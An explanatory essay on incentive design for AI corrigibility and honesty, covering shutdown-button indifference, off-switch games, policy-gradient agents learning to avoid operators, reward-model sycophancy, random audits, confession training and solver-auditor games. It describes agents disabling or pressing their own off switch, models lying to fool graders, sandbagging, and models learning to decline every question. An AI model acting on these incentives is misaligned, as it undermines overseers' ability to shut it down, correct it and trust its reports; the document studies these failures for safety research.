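An agent that is rewarded for finishing a task usually gets less reward if people switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) recounts the requirements for a safe shutdown button that Nate Soares and co-authors listed in 2015. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent this or to press the button itself, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

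Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, tries to meet these requirements by compensating the agent for being switched off. The agent receives a payment equal to

(expected reward if nobody presses the button) − (expected reward for shutting down).

Suppose the agent expects 10 from continuing its task and 2 from shutting down properly. With a payment of 8, it expects 10 in either case. The probability that someone will press the button therefore makes no difference to it:

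| What the agent does | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 10 |
| Disables the button at no cost | 10 |
| Presses the button itself at no cost | 10 |
| Disables the button at a cost of 0.01 | 9.99 |
| Repairs a broken button at a cost of 0.01 | 9.99 |

A rational agent in this position leaves the button alone if disabling it takes even a little effort, but lets it break if maintaining it takes even a little effort.

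The agent also has no reason to prepare for being switched off. *Human Control* (2023) explains that an indifferent agent plans as if no shutdown instruction could come. Suppose the agent could spend 0.1 on saving its work, which would raise the value of a shutdown from 2 to 5. The compensation would fall from 8 to 4.9, so the agent would expect a total of 9.9 instead of 10. It therefore has a strict incentive not to save its work, even if an unexpected shutdown would do great damage.

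Mistakes in the compensation can create other strict incentives. If the compensation is 0.1 too low and the agent expects someone to press the button 30% of the time, it gains 0.03 by disabling the button. If the compensation is too high, the agent gains by pressing the button itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that the timing of the calculation matters. If the compensation reflects only what the agent expects once people are in a position to switch it off, the agent may still gain by never letting them get into that position. Indifference also gives an agent no reason to install off switches in other systems it builds.

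### Replies to indifference

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proposes giving the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. The agent is unsure whether its plan is good for a person and assumes that the person knows better. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is strictly best, worth 2 on average, because the person will stop the plan if it is bad.

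This incentive shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is certain that the plan is worth 4, waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is also worth 4, so waiting and acting are tied again. If the person wrongly stops good plans 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 3.6, and the agent does strictly better by going ahead without asking. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes the same point about people who are likely to choose badly.

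Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that a broad class of agents will not stay neutral about shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions of his theorem, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent always prefers a higher chance of a better result. Such an agent will prevent its shutdown if it expects to do more good by continuing, and cause it if it expects to do more good by stopping. It would be neutral only if the two were exactly balanced, and any small change in what it expects to achieve could upset that.

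Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between longer and shorter runs, which is different from valuing them equally. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music will probably still be undecided if the law job pays one pound more. If they valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra pound would lead them to choose law. A lack of preference can therefore persist through small changes that would end indifference.

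### What training would do with an off switch

These arguments concern agents that choose according to their preferences. A trained agent's behaviour towards an off switch also depends on how it learned. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut worth 10 or a detour worth 8, but half the time it takes the shortcut, an operator takes control and drives it back, so it earns nothing. Policy-gradient training uses the rewards of whole runs, including the interrupted ones. The shortcut therefore earns 5 on average, less than the detour, and the robot learns to avoid the operator by taking the detour.

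Q-learning can behave differently because it estimates the value of each step as if the best available actions will follow. If the operator's intervention only overrides the robot's actions, the estimated value of the shortcut stays at 10. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes this as a kind of built-in indifference, since such a learner does not account for the possibility that people will change its behaviour later. *The Off-Switch Game* reports that methods like Q-learning still learn the best policy for the task despite interruptions, if the frequency of interruptions is limited.

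If the compensation were exact, a policy gradient would not train the robot either to avoid the operator or to cooperate. Habits learned on other tasks could then determine its behavior through shared weights. A coding agent that has often earned rewards by removing obstacles might treat a shutdown script as another obstacle, even if disabling it brought no extra reward.

In a 2024 experiment, Thornley and four co-authors tried to train neutrality directly in simple agents in small grid worlds. They reduced an agent's reward when it kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to pursue their goal effectively within each length and to choose between lengths more or less at random. The experiment did not rely on a tie, because an agent that always chose the longer run would have earned less reward than one that varied its choice.

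## Making truth strictly best, and what that costs

When truth and lying earn the same reward, a developer can add a reward for truth, which makes the incentive gap positive. A rational agent would respond to any positive gap, but a small one may barely change a learned policy, and a grader's mistakes can reverse it so that lying earns more.

### How large the gap has to be

Under a KL penalty of weight β, tied answers keep their original odds. If truth earns γ more than a lie, the best policy, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive it, multiplies the odds of truth over that lie by

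e^(γ/β).

With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 gives a factor of 1.1. A factor of 100 needs a gap of 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, which is nearly half of what a correct answer earns under a right-or-wrong reward. If the reference model tells the truth 10% of the time, the best policy tells the truth this often:

| Gap | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 23% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 23% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
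| 0.46 | 92% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Longer training doesn't change these figures, because they describe the policy that training converges to. Lowering β does change them, but it also weakens the penalty that preserves the reference model's other behaviors, including useful ones.

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, shows that k rounds of this have the same ideal result as a single run with a penalty of β/k. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 in favour of truth would multiply the odds of truth by about 100 after 46 rounds, and an equal gap in favour of lying would multiply the odds of lying by the same factor.

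### When the grader overrates the lie

Suppose a developer intends truth to earn 0.05 more than a lie, but the grader overrates the lie by 0.08. The lie then earns 0.03 more than the truth. Training multiplies the odds of truth by 0.74 at β = 0.1 and by 0.05 at β = 0.01. A lower penalty β makes a small honesty reward more effective, but it also makes a small grading error more harmful.

With a pass-or-fail grader, the gap is the rate at which the grader accepts true reports minus the rate at which it accepts the lie. When there is only one kind of lie, this gap is the quantity J from the work on faulty checkers. *Rate or Fate?* finds that grading errors slow learning when J is positive and reverse it when J is negative. Its experiments with Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems showed the same reversal.

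That theory treats all wrong answers alike, whereas the incentive gap depends on the kind of lie the grader accepts most often. If a grader accepts 90% of true reports and 30% of lies overall, J is 0.6. But if it accepts 95% of one kind of lie, the incentive gap is −0.05, and training will favour that kind.

Many developers use a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested such models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

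They also show that training can make honesty less likely even when honest answers earn more on average. Suppose every honest answer earns 0.5, while 90% of dishonest, agreeing answers earn 0.35 and the other 10% earn 0.9, for an average of about 0.41. Training raises the odds of honesty by 8% at β = 1 but cuts them by a factor of 5.7 at β = 0.1, because the weaker penalty lets the few high-scoring dishonest answers dominate.

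Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In this example, the penalty is about 0.17 at β = 0.1. It would return honesty to its starting rate but not raise it above that rate. It would also require a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and training could exploit any errors the detector made.

### Random audits

Where checking every report would cost too much, a developer can check some at random and penalize the lies that the checks reveal. Let g be what a lie gains when nobody checks, a the audit rate and F the penalty. An audit detects a share d of lies and wrongly flags a share f of true reports. Truth then earns −afF on average and a lie earns g − adF, so

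γ = a(d − f)F − g, which gives a = (g + γ)/((d − f)F).

Suppose a lie gains 0.1, and audits detect 80% of lies but wrongly flag 5% of true reports. To create a gap of 0.46, the developer needs these audit rates:

| Penalty | Share of reports to audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0.75% |

With a penalty below about 0.75, even auditing everything would not be enough. Huge penalties with very few audits, which seem best in the table, would work on someone who could calculate the average, but a policy that learns from samples would be penalised for only one lie in 167 at the lowest audit rate.

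Standard GRPO makes this worse because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. Suppose a group has four truthful answers and four lies, and the penalty for a detected lie is 100. If no audit detects a lie, rewards differ only by the 0.1 gained from lying, and the division turns this into an advantage of +1 for each lie, or +4 in total. If an audit detects one lie, the four lies' advantages sum to about −1.5. At an audit rate of 0.75%, that happens in only about 2.4% of such groups. Training would therefore favour lying even though truthful answers receive 0.46 more reward on average.

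A developer can avoid this by leaving out the division, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) do in *Honesty Is a Race*. The problem also disappears if lying gains nothing, because groups without a detected lie then produce no push towards lying.

### Paying for honesty directly

A developer can also reward a model for admitting ignorance instead of guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so declining is better whenever p is below λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and about 99% for λ = 100. The incentive is weak near the threshold. With λ = 1, a model with a 49% chance of being right gains only 0.02 by declining.

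Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared this reward, with λ = 1, with one that scores admissions of ignorance as wrong answers. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions, with retrieved documents to help:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
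| Reward with a neutral score for declining | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the honesty term lowered the share of wrong answers by about 29 percentage points and the share of right answers by about 8. The size of the reward for declining also mattered. On one of the four question sets, a reward of 0.5 for declining reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% but raised unanswered questions from 24% to 34%.

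Such a reward can also teach a model to decline every question. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this often happened. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. The admissions get the highest reward in those groups, so the model learns to decline before it learns to answer questions within its ability. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are equal and learning stops.

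Their remedy rewards declining only if every attempt in the group is wrong. If any attempt is right, declining and answering wrongly both earn −1. They also train first on part of the data with a plain right-or-wrong reward. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B then answered 42.7% correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed reward. The remedy recovers accuracy by weakening the reward for declining. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer, and declining will earn no more than a wrong answer in those groups.

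Rewarding one honest statement too much can make another less likely. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to judge whether programs were correct. A model earned b for saying "correct", whether or not the program was correct, and r for saying "buggy" with a working counterexample. If its counterexamples work with probability p, saying "buggy" about a buggy program earns pr on average, so honesty earns more than falsely saying "correct" when pr is greater than b. For one of their code models, p was 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b.

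With pr/b raised to 3, two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Calling a correct program buggy always earned 0, so truth was strictly best even for those programs. The large rewards for finding bugs apparently overwhelmed that incentive because the same weights judge both correct and buggy programs. At a ratio of 2, the models recognized correct programs about as often as before training.

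### A separate reward for confessions

OpenAI has tested a method that asks a model to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists what a good answer should have done and reports whether the model complied. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the confession is rewarded only for honesty, and admitting misconduct doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

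Without this separation, a false denial can earn more than an honest confession. Suppose a model has earned 1 by cheating on a coding test, and a judge accepts an honest confession 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. An accepted answer earns another 1. With separate rewards, confessing earns 0.4 more on average. If the model lost its original reward by confessing, denying would earn 0.6 more.

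Honesty is strictly best here only if the judge accepts honest confessions more often than lies. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually will, because a model that has cheated can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for hidden ones.

They tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by labelling sentences with false word counts. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the main answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. This supports the argument in a case where the fault is easy to point out.

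In tests outside the training tasks, confession training generally made models more likely to admit misconduct that broke a specific requirement. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Models were also less likely to confess when they had misunderstood the task than when they had broken its rules on purpose.

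Predicting future conduct appears to be harder for a model than confessing to a past answer it can still see. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when models received only a description of a situation, their predictions of what they would do were almost uninformative and understated their harmful behaviour. The paper didn't test confession training, but its results suggest that developers shouldn't rely on honest confessions about past answers to predict future misconduct.

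### Training a solver and an auditor together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of choosing rewards for two interacting models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to challenge. The designer looks for rewards that lead both models to behave well, given that each adapts to the other.

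In the basic version, misbehaviour gives the solver an extra benefit Ω, and a successful audit costs it D. Its incentive to behave well is the audit rate times D, minus Ω. The auditor earns C for catching misconduct but pays k for every audit. If there is no further charge for a false alarm, the game has one equilibrium, with

audit rate = Ω/D and rate of good behaviour = (C − k)/C.

With Ω = 0.2, D = 2, C = 1 and k = 0.1, the auditor checks 10% of answers and the solver behaves well 90% of the time. Doubling the penalty D leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged, because the auditor responds by checking half as often. Halving the cost of an audit raises the rate of good behaviour to 95%.

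This equilibrium isn't strict, because the solver earns the same for good and bad behaviour and the auditor earns the same whether or not it checks. Agarwal and colleagues note that it is generally not stable either, so they don't expect training to settle there. If the solver sometimes makes honest mistakes and the final judge is imperfect, large enough rewards can create an equilibrium in which the solver always tries to behave well. That equilibrium can be strict, but it requires the auditor to check every answer.

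The paper's alternative is to keep changing the rewards. In the main experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B served as solver and auditor. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined, and the auditor either wrote a test to expose a bug or declined. Ground-truth tests determined whether the program was correct. After each round of training, a controller measured the results on held-out problems and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favouring those that had recently worked well.

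Over 80 rounds, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's outputs on validation problems. The main baselines used fixed rewards or trained only a solver, and the best of them ended at 59.8%, so adaptive rewards produced 52% fewer wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, wrong programs made up 56.8% of outputs, compared with 84.0% under a fixed right-or-wrong reward, a 32% reduction.

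Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. The solver chose well when to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the validation problems it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the model with the fixed right-or-wrong reward. Each method had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference.

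One of the fixed rewards reproduced the failure seen in the earlier checker game. As the solver improved, the auditor stopped checking, and partway through training it left 99.7% of programs unchallenged. Under this reward, an undetected wrong program earned the solver 0.1, the same as declining to submit one. Once the auditor stopped checking, the solver had a strict incentive to guess, because an attempt might succeed and earn 1.

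The paper also proposes, but does not test, a safeguard against this. A judge would review every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Suppose that share is 5% and the judge has the same error rates as in the audit example above. Even if the auditor never flags anything, a penalty of 15 keeps the gap at about 0.46. The safeguard could still fail if the auditor flagged every true answer and no lies. The judge would then penalize 5% of true answers but only 4% of lies, so lying would have a higher expected reward than telling the truth.

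### Relying on an honest starting model

Weak incentives can be enough to keep an already honest model honest if the tie in reward between honest and dishonest answers is exact, sampling noise is small, rewards on other tasks don't change the same habits, and the update rule or a KL penalty preserves the model's initial preference for honesty.

The KL penalty can keep a policy mostly honest even when lying earns slightly more than telling the truth. Suppose the reference model is honest 99% of the time and a lie earns 0.1 more than the truth. The best policy is honest 97% of the time at β = 0.1, 40% at β = 0.02 and less than 1% at β = 0.01. Many training runs lack this protection. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, set β to zero. Replacing the reference model during training also weakens the protection, because the penalty then preserves any dishonesty that has already developed.

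Later training can quickly make an initially honest model less honest. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B became much less willing to admit ignorance after training on ordinary question-answering data. Training a model to reproduce answers directly discourages it from declining, so this was not drift between equally rewarded options. Simple classifiers could still predict from the model's internal activity which questions it could answer, and about 60 updates of honesty training restored much of its honesty.

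Shi and colleagues also found an easier repair. They returned selected neurons to their original values and adjusted them to work with the rest of the trained model. The model's score for recognizing unanswerable questions about things that do not exist rose from 35 to 72, while its accuracy on the new task fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%. Honesty may therefore be easy to restore if the developer tests for its loss.

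Ordinary capability tests may not reveal that loss. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), mixing 1% misaligned examples into the training data for Qwen2.5-7B reduced its honesty by 25% compared with the original model. The misaligned examples did not cause a systematic decline in general ability.

In such cases, a strict reward for truth pushes a policy back towards honesty after a disturbance, whereas a tie leaves the policy where it is. But the reward does this only while training continues to apply it. A developer who trains a model for honesty and then fine-tunes it on unrelated data is again relying on the model being honest at the start.

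### When strict incentives fail too

A strict incentive cannot strengthen an honest answer that the model never produces. If the model produces the honest answer only rarely, other habits may displace it before training has rewarded it often enough.

Bottman and Oblomkov observed this kind of race in a logic task where a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. The model could bluff for a guaranteed reward or give an honest answer with supporting work, which earned a larger reward if a checker accepted it. At the start, honesty earned 5% less on average than bluffing. In all four runs with the checker, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model's supporting work improved. In four comparison runs, honest answers earned the larger reward at random, at the model's initial success rate, so better work brought no extra reward. Honesty collapsed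 in all four. Both setups created the same incentive at the start, so the initial gap alone could not predict the outcome.

Even when honesty earned slightly more reward from the start, it often declined at first. On code it fell almost to zero, because training rewarded the model for calling the correct programs in its data correct, and the model initially began calling buggy programs correct too. Stopping training during this dip would have left a mostly dishonest model despite a strict incentive for honesty.

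The researchers recommend a large reward for honesty at first, then a smaller one once the model is good at earning it. On a harder version of the logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest after the reward fell to a level at which honesty had initially earned 8% less than bluffing. Models trained at that level from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and none was more than 47% honest after 160 steps. A strong incentive may therefore be needed for only part of training, but the test covered only three runs of one small model.

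The reward makes truth best only in the situations that training covers, so new situations are a further risk, though honesty sometimes carries over to them. After Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, its wrong answers on school mathematics fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its right answers rose slightly. The adaptive solver also produced fewer wrong programs on an unfamiliar benchmark, but it declined so often that it scored lower overall than the untrained model on the designers' own measure of value.

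Even when true reports earn strictly more reward, a model that aims to satisfy the grader can also earn as much as one that aims to tell the truth. A developer could try to tell which aim a model has by testing it on questions where the developer knows the truth and the grader is known to make mistakes.
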